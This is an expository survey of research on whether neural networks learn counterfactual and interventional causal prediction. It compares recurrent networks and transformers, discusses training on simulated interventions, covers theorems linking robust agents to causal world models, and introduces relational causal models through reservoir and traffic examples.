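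## Whether recurrence is worse than attention at counterfactual prediction

Clamping and self-delusion work the same way in an LSTM as in a transformer. The choice of network might matter more for unit-level counterfactuals, where the network has to recover the noise in one past case. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a counterfactual rollout that skips this step is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". A transformer can look up the past case when asked about it, but a recurrent network must already have kept it in its hidden state.

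### One equation, four networks

Miller and colleagues compared four networks on the equation y = βx + u. Each training sequence comes from a new system with its own β and has the form

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₙ, yₙ, z, x′

The sequence starts with between 1 and 50 observed pairs. The index z then picks out one of them, and the network has to predict what y would have been in that case if x had been x′. Suppose that β is 2 and the pairs are (1, 2.5), (3, 7) and (4, 7.2), so that the noise in the three cases is 0.5, 1 and −0.8. For x′ = 5, the right answer is 10.5 if z is 1, 11 if z is 2 and 9.2 if z is 3. The network receives neither β nor the noise, but it can get the answer from

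y′ = y_z + β(x′ − x_z)

This requires estimating β from all the pairs and copying two numbers from one of them.

Miller and colleagues trained a transformer with the GPT-2 design, an LSTM, a GRU and an Elman network from scratch on 12.8 million such sequences. They report that all four learned the task, and that the transformer had the lowest error and needed the fewest examples. But once a prompt contained 17 or more pairs, the transformer, the LSTM and the GRU did not differ significantly, and only the Elman network was significantly worse.

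The networks also differed greatly in size. The transformer had 12 layers and the recurrent networks had three, all with a width of 256. Assuming standard designs, the transformer had about 9.4 million weights, the LSTM 1.6 million, the GRU 1.2 million and the Elman network 0.4 million. Miller and colleagues tried two or three layers and three different widths for the recurrent networks, and chose the largest combination for each network, so even larger ones might have done better. The transformer's advantage on short prompts may therefore be partly due to its size.

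Training penalized only errors in the counterfactual answer, and a simulator supplied every correct answer. *CAFE* (2026) relies on similar supervision. Its 12-layer transformer trains on simulated tasks, then takes an observational dataset and one individual's record and predicts that individual's outcome under a different treatment. In both cases, the simulator determines how noise enters the equations, which no log or experiment could reveal for the two rivers. The results show that networks can learn to compute counterfactuals from examples of correct ones, but not that they would learn this from records alone.

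### How much of the accuracy comes from the noise

A network can do well on this task without recovering the noise of case z. The correct answers have a variance of 169, which is the mean squared error of a network that always outputs zero. Within any one system, however, the noise has a variance of only 1, so a network that estimated β and the average noise from the pairs but ignored z would have an error of about 1. Almost all of the improvement over always outputting zero therefore comes from learning about the system, and only an error below 1 is evidence of noise abduction. Miller and colleagues describe the transformer's error on long prompts as near optimal, which would put it below 1.

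Their tests with other equations are less convincing. They trained eight-layer transformers on three further kinds of system and tested them with 35 pairs per prompt. They point out that the errors were far below the variance of the answers. But the settings of the simulation also imply how well an ideal forecaster would do if it knew the system and ignored the noise of case z:

| Equation | Variance of the answers | Transformer's error | Ideal forecaster that ignores z |
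|---|---|---|---|
| y = tanh((βx + u)/13) | 0.314 | 0.0058 | at most 0.0059 |
| y = sigmoid((βx + u)/13) | 0.036 | 0.0005 | at most 0.0004 |
| y proportional to βxu | 0.789 | 0.0437 | about 0.046 |

The transformer was not clearly better than this forecaster on any of the three equations. The result on the last equation is especially informative because the exact answer, y_z · x′/x_z, doesn't even require an estimate of β. These networks could have reached their scores with good interventional forecasts.

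### Attention, depth and varied data

Miller and colleagues trained transformers without attention and transformers with only attention to find out which parts matter. The error fell as the prompt included more pairs when the model had only attention, but stayed at the variance of the answers when it had none. A transformer needs attention because nothing else in it moves information between positions, so without attention it can only predict the answer from x′. But a recurrent network moves information through its hidden state, so this test doesn't show that attention is better than recurrence.

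Miller and colleagues also varied depth, spreading a total of eight attention heads over one, two, four or eight layers. Deeper networks had lower errors, and the one-layer network did no better with 50 pairs than with one. This fits the idea that the lookup takes several steps, with one layer finding the right pair and later layers using it. However, in the standard design each extra layer also adds weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

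The third factor was the variety of the training data. Each system's β and noise depend on a hidden parameter, and the researchers varied how many values of this parameter occurred in training. Errors fell as variety increased, and roughly ten equally common values were enough for good performance. This held even when the test systems came from a different distribution than the training systems.

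In a final experiment, the recurrent networks did at least as well as the transformer. Miller and colleagues simulated populations of predators and prey that influence each other while random shocks hit both. The networks were given one complete run, observed at irregular times, and then new starting populations. They had to predict the whole run from the new start with the same shocks. If a shock had raised the number of prey by 0.2 at some moment, the new run had to include the same increase at that moment. The Elman network, the simplest of the four, had the lowest average error and the transformer had the highest, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The networks were trained for only 10,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for the linear equation, so this is weak evidence for recurrence, but it is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for attention.

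Transformers fare better in comparisons on treatment effects. The Causal Transformer had lower errors than the recurrent CRN, and Li and colleagues' transformer beat a GRU in most settings in their work on conflict and forest loss. But these models make interventional forecasts, which don't require retrieving the noise of one past case.

### Looking up one case in a fixed-size state

Theory suggests that recurrent networks should struggle with retrieval. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) analyses a task in which a network reads N symbols and then a position, and has to output the symbol at that position. Using the index z in Miller and colleagues' prompts requires much the same kind of retrieval.

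The proof imagines two people with copies of the same recurrent network. The first feeds it N zeros and ones, then sends only the hidden state to the second, who enters a position and reads off the answer. If the network works for every position, the second person can recover the entire sequence from the hidden state. The state must therefore hold at least N bits, and a state of m numbers with p bits each needs

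m ≥ N/p

A transformer keeps its whole input available, so it can do the task with a single layer whose width grows only with the logarithm of N.

The limit applies because the position z comes last. If z came before the pairs, a recurrent network could keep only the pair it needed and a few running totals for estimating β. Counterfactual questions usually come last because people ask them after they know the outcome.

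But the limit is often too high to matter. Bhattamishra and colleagues calculate that a state of 128 64-bit numbers reaches it only at about 8,000 symbols. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, each x and y consisted of five numbers, so even 50 pairs amounted to only 500 numbers. The GRU's three layers held 768 numbers, enough for every pair, which may be why it kept up with the transformer.

Recurrent networks can fail long before their input exceeds their memory capacity. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network on a lookup task with 64 possible symbols, using up to six layers and a width of 256. Accuracy declined on sequences of more than 100 symbols, even though 100 such symbols need only 600 bits. A one-layer transformer of width 64 learned the task almost perfectly within a few thousand training steps.

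In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in copying. They proved that a network with a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy random strings that contain more information than the state can hold. In practice, transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-state network to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. An LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but not strings of that length. It was also the smallest network in the comparison, with 40 million weights instead of 160 million, because larger LSTMs were hard to train.

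Attention also has weaknesses. Bhattamishra and colleagues also studied a task in which the network checks whether two kinds of brackets match, with at most two open at any time. A recurrent network needs only a small state for this, because it can discard each pair of brackets once it closes. A one-layer transformer has to grow in proportion to the length of the text, although a two-layer transformer doesn't. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) includes a proof that adding a single transformer layer to a recurrent network gives it enough expressive power for retrieval, so a designer can combine a running summary with exact lookup.

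### Capacity that training leaves unused

The most recent evidence on recall concerns linear attention, a type of recurrent network that language-model developers use because its cost per word doesn't grow with the length of the text. It stores the past in a table of numbers S. At each step it adds the product of a key and a value, and a query q later reads out

(q · k₁)v₁ + (q · k₂)v₂ + … + (q · kₜ)vₜ

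If the keys are at right angles and have length 1, a query equal to one key returns exactly that key's value. If the keys are not at right angles, the values mix. For example, if the network stored 7 under the key (1, 0) and 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) returns 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 10 instead of 7. In the counterfactual formula, an error of 3 in y_z becomes an error of 3 in the answer. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out that such a memory degrades gradually as it stores more associations, and that the size of the table limits how many it can hold.

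Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured that limit by training small networks to read a list of paired symbols and return the second symbol of a pair when given the first. A network could retrieve about one pair for every 32 entries in its table. Adding weights without enlarging the table made little difference. A single layer of the size used in their language models retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

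Their language models made poor use of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave models a passage followed by an exact copy of it and measured how well they predicted each next token (a word or part of a word) in the copy. With passages of 2,048 tokens, a transformer was right 95% of the time and DeltaNet, a linear-attention model, 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was about 50%, roughly the same as when it hadn't seen the passage. Further training on copying raised it to 99.8% with the same table size. DeltaNet was also more accurate than the transformer on very long passages, with 62% at 16,384 tokens, whereas the transformer fell to 3% at 8,192.

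Recall is probably poor because ordinary text provides little training signal for it. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of the units in their text sample completed a rare pair that had already occurred in the same context. The specialised copying practice reduced DeltaNet's accuracy on passages it had not seen before from 49% to 22%. A milder approach worked better. For the last fifth of training, they repeated some sentences within the text and gave more weight to predictions that benefited from distant context. This closed the gap with an ordinary transformer on long-distance recall, but made general language modelling slightly worse.

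When a recurrent network has trouble retrieving a past case, the cause is thus often its training, at least as long as the record fits in the network's state. The same problem could arise with medical records. Forecasting a patient's next blood pressure rarely requires the exact readings from one day last spring, so training a network on such forecasts does little to teach it to keep them.

### Changing a variable inside the hidden state

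Even if a recurrent network's hidden state stores enough information, it mixes that information together and has no labelled entry for a user to overwrite. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested whether a user can still set a variable in such a state. They simulated two discs that move around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls. A GRU network with a hidden state of 192 numbers received the discs' positions and velocities for a few steps. They aimed to change one disc's velocity with a single edit to the hidden state, then have the network predict the next 12 steps without further input.

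To find the right edit, Liu and Chen ran the network on 1,024 pairs of histories that were identical until the last observation, where one disc's velocity differed. They subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair and extracted the main directions in which the states differed. They then used a linear formula to convert a requested change in velocity into a distance to move the hidden state along each direction. Edits along one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that worked. The two discs also have four velocity components in total, but Liu and Chen don't match individual directions to components.

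They then repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks. To pass, a network had to keep at least 80% of its rollouts within set error limits, both in scenes with collisions and in scenes without. Two of the networks passed. The third kept 97% of its rollouts within the limits in scenes with collisions, but only 71% in scenes without.

These pass rates are weaker evidence than they seem because the limits were loose. In scenes without collisions, the edited velocity could be wrong by about 0.14 to 0.16 and still pass, while the requested changes were 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. A network that left the velocity unchanged would therefore pass on this measure for the two smaller changes. Better evidence comes from the comparison with random edits of the same size, which failed in all three networks. The formula also worked for changes to both velocity components of a disc, although Liu and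 Chen had fitted it only to changes in one. About 90% of these rollouts passed, compared with 97% when the network observed the new velocities directly.

Attempts to change a disc's position were inconclusive. The intended edits passed the basic accuracy test, but so did random edits and making no edit. The largest shift was 0.20, and limits as loose as those for velocity would allow an error of at least 0.21. Liu and Chen don't conclude that position can't be set.

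The successful edits show that a user can set a variable in a recurrent network's hidden state and have the network's later predictions respond appropriately. They don't show that the network stores velocity in a separate place. By Liu and Chen's linear approximation, only 2% to 3% of an edit's effect remained in the original four directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the hidden state. The network's design also helped the edits succeed, since each disc had its own block of 64 numbers. The experiment didn't include a transformer, so it doesn't show whether attention would make such edits easier.

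The edited rollouts are interventional forecasts, although Liu and Chen call them counterfactual. The simulator has no random shocks, and the network observes nothing that happens after the edit. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that a counterfactual question reduces to an interventional one when there is no hidden noise to infer.

The training data also matter. Half of the runs used to train these networks included a change in velocity, followed by the simulator's correct continuation. Liu and Chen also trained networks on undisturbed runs only. When those networks observed a disc with two changed velocity components, 88% of their rollouts passed, but the researchers did not try editing their hidden states. The reservoir's log contains no interventions on flooding. If a network were trained on that log, changing "flood" to "no flood" inside it would wrongly lower the predicted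 risk of a power cut, just as clamping the flood entry does.

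## What training on interventional data changes

On test evenings, the operators set the reservoir's gates by coin toss. If the log marks these evenings, a network can learn from them the correct flood rates for open and closed gates, which the rest of the log doesn't provide. Without the marks, the network loses much of this benefit. Suppose the log mixes 500 unmarked test evenings, half of them with open gates, with 1,000 ordinary evenings. Floods then follow open gates on 190 of 750 evenings (25%) and closed gates on 220 of 750 (29%). Opening the gates looks slightly helpful, but neither figure gives the flood rate on ordinary evenings or shows the effect of the gates.

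### What an experiment adds and what it leaves open

The coin toss works because it makes the gates' position independent of the storm forecast. Bad forecasts are equally common on test evenings with open and closed gates, so any systematic difference in flooding comes from the gates. This holds even if nobody records the forecast or knows that it matters.

Experiments can also produce situations that passive records never contain. When two series, x and y, always decay together, it is impossible to tell from the records which of them drives the next value of x, but setting y to 0 once and observing the next x would reveal which one does.

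However, training a network on experiments that set one variable doesn't teach it what happens when someone sets another. The power cuts, for example, come from storms, not floods. On the 250 test evenings with closed gates, the power fails on 30 of the 100 evenings with a flood and on 20 of the 150 without one. A network trained on these evenings predicts a 30% risk of a power cut after "flood" and 13% after "no flood". Even though every entry comes from an experiment, a user who clamps "no flood" gets a misleading answer, because preventing the flood would leave the risk at 20%.

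The right answer can still be inferred from the test evenings, but less directly. The power fails on 20% of them whether the gates are open or closed, although floods are twice as common with closed gates. If floods tended to cause power cuts, the two rates would differ. Statisticians call the gates an instrumental variable here, because they influence a suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Estimating the size of an effect this way requires a further assumption, for example that the equations are linear or that opening the gates never causes a flood. Training a network only to predict the next entry does not specifically teach it to make this comparison.

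A model trained only on tests with fully open and fully closed gates also has to extrapolate to half-open gates. No experiment on the gates can distinguish the two rivers, which differ only in how the noise enters the flood equation.

### Two networks that differ only in their training

Thumm and colleagues used their DoTime simulator to measure how much training on interventional data adds when the network stays the same. They used a prior-fitted network, a transformer trained on many simulated systems. After training, it makes predictions about a new system from that system's data, without any change to its weights. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this approach had been hard to extend to time series because researchers lacked simulators that produce suitable interventional data.

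Thumm and colleagues trained pairs of networks with identical capacity, one with interventional context and one with observational context only. Both then had to predict the outcome of an intervention in new simulated systems. The main score, direction accuracy, is the share of cases in which the prediction has the correct sign. They trained a separate pair for each of three causal structures:

- **Back-door**: the data include the common cause of the action and the outcome, as if the reservoir's log contained the storm forecast.
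- **Front-door**: the action works through a recorded intermediate step, as the operators' orders work through the actual gate position.
- **Instrumental variable**: a recorded variable influences the action but affects the outcome only through it, as in the test of floods and power cuts.

The table gives the interventional network's advantage in percentage points. Each figure for a single structure has a standard error of about 3 points.

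| Structure | 200 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door | 14 | 12 | 17 | 17 |
| Front-door | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Instrumental variable | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Observational data are enough in principle to calculate the effect in the back-door case, but the network trained on them often got it wrong. With 200 steps, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the network trained on interventional data.

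The four lengths use the same population of simulated systems over increasingly long periods, so they are not independent tests. Thumm and colleagues provided better evidence of reliability by retraining all the networks from three random seeds and testing them at 200 steps. The interventional network did better in all nine comparisons, with an average lead of 14 points for back-door, 4 for front-door and 9 for instrumental variable. The table shows a larger lead for front-door than for instrumental variable, so it is unclear which of the two benefits more.

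A more serious restriction is that causes in the main experiment affect other variables only within the same time step, so the networks didn't have to learn how an intervention on one variable affects another over several steps. Thumm and colleagues repeated the experiment with lagged effects, but with only one seed. The lead was 12, 4 and 6 points for the three structures, or 7 points overall, compared with 8 points without lags on the same number of cases.

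The advantage was also smaller in a second family of simulated systems, whose series are designed to depart from their running average. The overall advantage there was 2 to 5 points, and for instrumental variables it ranged from −2 to 1. According to the paper's summary, the advantage is positive in every structure, length and seed tested, but this holds only for the first family.

Thumm and colleagues tested whether the interventional network does better only because it receives the value of the intervention at test time. They gave this value to two general-purpose models without interventional training, TabPFN and Chronos-2, and it helped neither. However, when they combined TabPFN with standard back-door and front-door corrections, it was right in 67% of the 480 test cases, compared with 64% for the interventional network. A model without interventional training can thus do about as well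 if someone supplies the right calculation, as treatment-effect researchers argue.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. In a broader test with eight structures, the interventional network scored 66% and the observational one 57%, but a forecast that repeated the outcome's earlier average scored 67%. That forecast doesn't use the action, so the measure must also reward guessing the sign of the outcome itself. The difference between the two networks is more informative than either score, but it nearly vanished on systems unlike those in training. The interventional network scored 1 point lower than the observational one when the system's rules switched over time, and 2 points higher in continuous time.

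Some evidence comes from a real system. A network of the same kind, trained only on simulations, predicted the level of a signal in a wind tunnel after a disturbance with an error of 661, compared with 1,265 for a forecast that repeated the last value. But its predictions hardly varied between runs and didn't track how the runs actually differed. The test also didn't include a network trained on observational data, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from interventional training.

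### A recurrent network that runs experiments

The DoTime networks are transformers, but there is earlier evidence that recurrent networks can also use interventions. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with 192 hidden units to investigate causal systems of five variables, one of them hidden. Each variable is the sum of its causes, each multiplied by −1 or 1, plus a little noise.

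The network gets four steps to gather information about a new system. The environment then sets one variable to −5, and the network has to pick the variable that will have the highest value. Its reward is the value of the variable it picks. Training adjusts the weights over many systems. The weights are then fixed, and the network is tested on 408 causal graphs that did not occur in training.

The networks differed in what they could do during the four steps:

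- An observational network only watches the system run undisturbed.
- A conditional network picks a variable and sees a case in which that variable happens to be 5.
- An interventional network picks a variable and sets it to 5.

This design separates the two benefits of experiments. A value of 5 is far outside the normal range, so the conditional network's data include situations that an ordinary record would almost never contain. But the variable is still linked to its causes in those data, and only the interventional network gets data with that link broken.

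A pair of systems shows why this matters. Let H be hidden and let e₁ and e₂ be noise with the same spread as H:

A = H + e₁, B = H + e₂  or  A = H + e₁, B = A − H + e₂

Both systems produce the same distribution of A and B, so no number of observations of A and B could distinguish them. When A happens to be 5, the best estimate of H is 2.5, and B averages 2.5 in either system. If someone sets A to 5, H stays around 0, and B averages 0 in the first system and 5 in the second, so one intervention would distinguish them.

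The results fit this account. The observational networks did worse than the conditional one, so access to extreme values helped. The interventional network was only slightly better than the conditional one overall (p = 0.06), but it did clearly better where a hidden common cause affected the variable in the final question (p = 0.00001). It also got more reward than a network that chose its interventions at random, so it had learned which interventions were useful.

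In a third condition, the final question was counterfactual, and the network had to say which variable would have been highest in the last step if the intervention had been different but the noise had been the same. This network did better than the interventional network only when several variables had the same expected value and the noise determined which was highest. This is good evidence of noise abduction in an LSTM, because knowing the system isn't enough to break such a tie.

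Even the observational and conditional networks had some interventional training. Their rewards came from the final step, in which the environment had set a variable, so over many episodes they could learn what interventions do. This may explain how the conditional network earned more than the best possible player who relies on correlations alone. The experiment shows that recurrent networks can learn to use interventions, but not that an LSTM trained to predict logged data would learn to do the same, although the transformers in Lampinen and colleagues' work learned to experiment by imitating an expert.

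### When observations crowd out experiments

A network that can use experiments may stop using them when its input also contains observations. This happened to the networks that Xun trained on a mixture of the two. They often relied on the misleading correlation that a hidden common cause produced between X and Y. The simulated systems are examples of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses once one accounts for another variable.

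Xun then tested one such network with its weights fixed. The wording of the question also stayed the same. Each question came with four experiments on X and a varying number of observations:

| Observations added | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Two | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| Four | 17 | 9 | 11 |

The same 37 systems appear in each row, so at least five of them must have gone from the correct answer to the opposite one, even though there was just as much experimental evidence.

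The numbers in the observations caused most of the errors. On 33 systems, the network got the direction right in 16 cases when given four genuine observations, and in 25 when Xun replaced their values with zeros. It got 21 right with observations from a different system, and 20 when the values were shuffled to destroy the correlation. So even irrelevant observations weakened the effect of the experiments, and the system's own correlation weakened it further.

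Xun's explanation is that following the correlation usually worked in training. The hidden common cause affected only a few pairs of variables, so the observations pointed in the right direction for most questions. The network therefore learned to follow the correlation, which failed in the cases chosen for the test.

Xun raised the share of interventional training examples from 0% to 100% for networks that received only observations with each question. The predicted effects grew larger, but the networks did not get steadily better at predicting their direction. The hidden cause makes this result weaker than it sounds.

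A network with 0.93 billion weights instead of 26 million had the same weakness. With mixed evidence, it predicted the wrong direction of effect in 14 of 44 systems, while an equally large network trained and tested only on experiments did so in 3 of 50. But both large networks predicted much weaker effects than their smaller counterparts, and the one trained only on experiments predicted almost no effect in 33 systems.

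The good results are also open to doubt because raising X raised Y in every system of the main test, so a network could score well by always predicting an increase. Xun checked this on systems from CLadder, an existing benchmark of causal questions. The effect was negative in 27 of them, and the small network trained only on experiments still predicted an increase in 24 of those. Its 41 correct answers out of 50 in the main test therefore overstate how well it uses experimental evidence. Retraining with effects in both directions helped on the original type of system but did not remove the bias towards predicting an increase on CLadder.

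### Learning from simulated counterfactuals

A simulator can also supply the answers to unit-level counterfactual questions, and *CAFE* trains its transformer on such answers. For each training task, a program draws a causal graph, functions and noise at random. It generates a dataset of observations and then computes what would have happened to particular individuals under a different treatment. As in counterfactual teaching, the transformer learns from answers it could not have observed itself, but it never receives the graph.

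The theory behind the method assumes that the data include every relevant variable, that there are no causal loops, and that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. The last assumption excludes systems such as Y = X xor U. Under these assumptions, the graph and the distribution of the data together determine each individual's counterfactual outcome, so with unlimited data only the graph can remain uncertain.

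That uncertainty can be considerable. In one test, a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable X all have a correlation of one half with one another. The three variables could have arisen in any of six causal orders, and all six produce the same data. Suppose that an individual had T = 1 and Y = 2, and we ask what Y would have been with T = −1:

| Causal order | Counterfactual Y | Share of the six orders |
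|---|---|---|
| Y comes before T | 2 | 1/2 |
| T comes first | 1 | 1/3 |
| X, then T, then Y | 1.33 | 1/6 |

Ideally, the network would output the whole distribution, with these shares as probabilities. Given 1,000 observations, it came close to this. More data would make the estimates of the three possible values more precise but would not make any of the values more probable.

The probabilities come from the simulator, which generates all six orders equally often. A simulator that produced only back-door graphs, in which the treatment affects nothing but the outcome, would allow only the order X, T, Y. An ideal network trained on it would answer 1.33 with certainty from the same observations.

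*CAFE* shows how much this matters by comparing its network with a second one that had the same design and training procedure, but whose simulator was restricted to back-door graphs. The two networks did about equally well on four test problems that fit this restriction, but the restricted network was worse on all four that didn't. In one of those four, the outcome causes the treatment, so a different treatment would have left the outcome unchanged. The original network's error on that problem was 0.00, and the restricted network's was 1.20.

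The method can tolerate some violations of its assumptions. In a simulated valve factory with 104 hidden variables, the network predicted whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. For one force, it was right about 98% of the time, compared with 93% to 94% for assuming that the inspection result would not change. For a second force, it was right every time, compared with at most 12% for assuming no change. But these answers also come from a simulator, and the network's accuracy on real valves would depend on how closely its training simulator resembles the factory.

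### What a system that adapts well must have learned

It is hard to tell from a few test scores whether a network has learned a causal model from interventions. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The result doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training.

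In this setting, an agent sees some variables, makes a decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. Someone may intervene on the environment before the decision, and the agent knows what the intervention is. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls below the best possible one.

A simple case shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. A resident parks beside the river and decides each evening whether to move the car. Moving it costs 0.3 and losing it to a flood costs 1, so the resident should move it whenever the flood risk is above 30%. Now someone tells the resident that the gates will be open, and that with probability p the street will flood regardless. The risk is

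p + (1 − p) × 0.2

which reaches 30% at p = 1/8. An observer who doesn't know the effect of the gates can watch for the value of p at which the resident starts to move the car. Solving 1/8 + 7/8 × r = 0.3 then gives r = 0.2, the flood risk under do(open).

For closed gates, the resident hears instead that with probability p the street will stay dry regardless. The risk is then (1 − p) × 0.4, which falls to 30% at p = 1/4, and solving 3/4 × r = 0.3 gives r = 0.4. Both interventional probabilities can therefore be worked out from the resident's decisions. A resident who relied on the log's 28% and 24% would leave the car by the river under either setting, and would lose 0.1 more than necessary on average whenever someone closed the gates.

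Richens and Everitt apply this idea to whole systems in their proof. They combine interventions in different proportions, find the points at which the best decision changes, and work backwards from those points to the causal graph and its probabilities. The result covers every variable that influences the payoff, including hidden ones.

If an agent has small regret, the causal model an observer recovers from its decisions will be slightly inaccurate. If the resident tolerates an average loss of up to 0.02, the switch with open gates could come anywhere between p = 0.10 and p = 0.15. The observer's estimate of the 20% risk would then lie between about 18% and 22%. For small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may be unable to detect weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make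 decisions with small regret.

The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Moving the car doesn't change the river.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. If moving the car were always best, the resident's choices would reveal nothing about floods.
- The agent does well under interventions on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of these interventions.
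- The system isn't one of a measure-zero set of exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

The theorem applies to sequence models because its framework counts a forecast as a decision, with accuracy as the utility. But the third condition is by far the most demanding, and the forecasters in *WhatIf-Bench* did badly on a much easier test, in which only the inputs moved beyond their earlier range. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer interventions to have learned only part of the causal model.

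The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn the causal model, and therefore can't adapt, if its training data don't determine that model. The hierarchy theorem would still apply to a network trained on the reservoir's log, even if the network were rewarded for good decisions on ordinary evenings. The result does give developers a reason to train on many different interventions, because a network can't do well on all of them by learning correlations alone.

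Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove the first condition in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their proof covers agents whose actions change the environment, such as a robot that moves through a factory and handles its products. They also apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue many goals in one environment instead of adapting to interventions on it. If an agent can achieve sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible one, its choices determine each probability P of moving from one state to another under a given action, with an error of at most

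√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.10. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.14. An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need such a model, since it can choose the best action without knowing the exact probabilities. Richens and colleagues add that the model is encoded in the agent's choices, which doesn't prove that the agent uses it to plan.

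Their proof requires the agent to see the full state of the environment, so it doesn't cover a reservoir whose storm forecast is hidden from the agent. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this work to what an agent must keep in memory, which is relevant to a recurrent network that has to infer hidden conditions from the past.

Even when the full state is visible, the probabilities of moving between states are not enough to answer some causal questions. If a flood and a power cut usually begin in the same time step, these probabilities may not show whether one causes the other. An agent can still pursue any goal with its usual actions without knowing this. But if someone kept the river out with sandbags, the agent would need to know whether the power would stay on. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge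 than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

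## What data about objects and their relations change

The interventions in the earlier examples change the values of variables in a fixed list, such as the gates, the flood and the harvest. The world can also change in ways the list doesn't cover. If the region builds a second reservoir upstream, a model of the first one has no variable for it and no way to represent which reservoir feeds which. Some researchers therefore want models to learn from data that describe objects and how they connect.

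The word "relational" has three meanings in this field. For Li and Li, a relation is a learned link between a cause and its effect. In 2018, Adam Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind built a "relational" recurrent network, which uses attention to compare separate items in its memory, but it still learned from ordinary sequences. In databases, relational data list objects and the connections between them, for example that one car is behind another or that a signal controls a crossing. Such data show which objects could influence which others, information that an ordinary record leaves out.

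### One braking rule for any number of cars

Suppose that cars drive in single file. Each driver has a preferred speed u but brakes to match the car ahead if it is slower, so the speed of car i is

vᵢ ← min(uᵢ, vᵢ₋₁)

where car i − 1 is directly ahead, and the leading car drives at its driver's preferred speed. Suppose also that the available records contain only scenes with two cars. An ordinary structural causal model of those scenes has two speed variables and no place for a third car. But the braking rule applies to any car and the one ahead of it, so it also covers a longer queue. The table shows speeds in km/h for five cars, with and without an intervention on car 2.

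| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 | Car 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred speed | 60 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 70 |
| No intervention | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| do(car 2 = 30) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| do(car 2 = 45) | 60 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| do(car 2 = 60) | 60 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 40 |

The intervention replaces only car 2's rule. Car 1 is unaffected because it is in front. Slowing car 2 to 30 slows every car behind it, but slowing it to 45 affects only car 3, since car 4 is already going slower than that.

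Preferred speeds are the noise in this example. If the record of a past case contains only the actual speeds, we can still work out exactly what would have happened if car 2 had been slower, but not if it had been faster, because we know only that the driver of car 3 wanted to go at least 50.

An intervention can also change a relation. If car 2 turns off the road, car 3 is directly behind car 1 and speeds up to 55. A model with a fixed causal graph cannot represent this change, but a model with a shared rule needs only the new order of the cars.

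*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) turns this idea into a general framework. A schema lists the types of object, the possible relations between them, and the attributes of each type. A skeleton lists the objects and relations in one particular scene. The model has one function for each attribute. In the simplest case, the function takes the object's own attributes and noise, along with the attributes of related objects. The number of related objects can vary, so the function often uses a summary of their attributes, such as the average or maximum. Applying the functions to a skeleton gives an ordinary structural causal model of that scene, in which do(X = x) has its usual meaning.

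In their main example, a pedestrian is supposed to cross only if the signal shows "walk", but does the opposite 40% of the time. A car is supposed to brake only if its signal shows "walk" or a pedestrian in its path is crossing, but does the opposite 20% of the time. In one scene, a single signal controls car 1 and two pedestrians, both of them in car 1's path. Car 2 has no signal and only one of the pedestrians in its path. If someone sets the signal to "walk", car 1 brakes with probability 0.8 whatever the pedestrians do. Car 2 responds only to its pedestrian, who crosses 60% of the time, so it brakes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If someone sets the signal to "drive", the probabilities are 0.58 for car 1 and 0.44 for car 2. The signal's effect is therefore 22 percentage points for car 1 and 12 for car 2, so a single figure can't describe the effect of signals on both cars,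 even though they follow the same rule.

### What the recorded scenes leave open

Even if all drivers follow one rule, records of two-car scenes don't determine how they would drive in a longer queue. The rule might include leaving extra room when two or more cars are ahead, by driving 10 km/h slower than the car in front. No driver in a two-car scene has two cars ahead, so the records would be the same with or without this part of the rule. But car 3 in the five-car queue would drive at 40 km/h instead of 50, even without an intervention.

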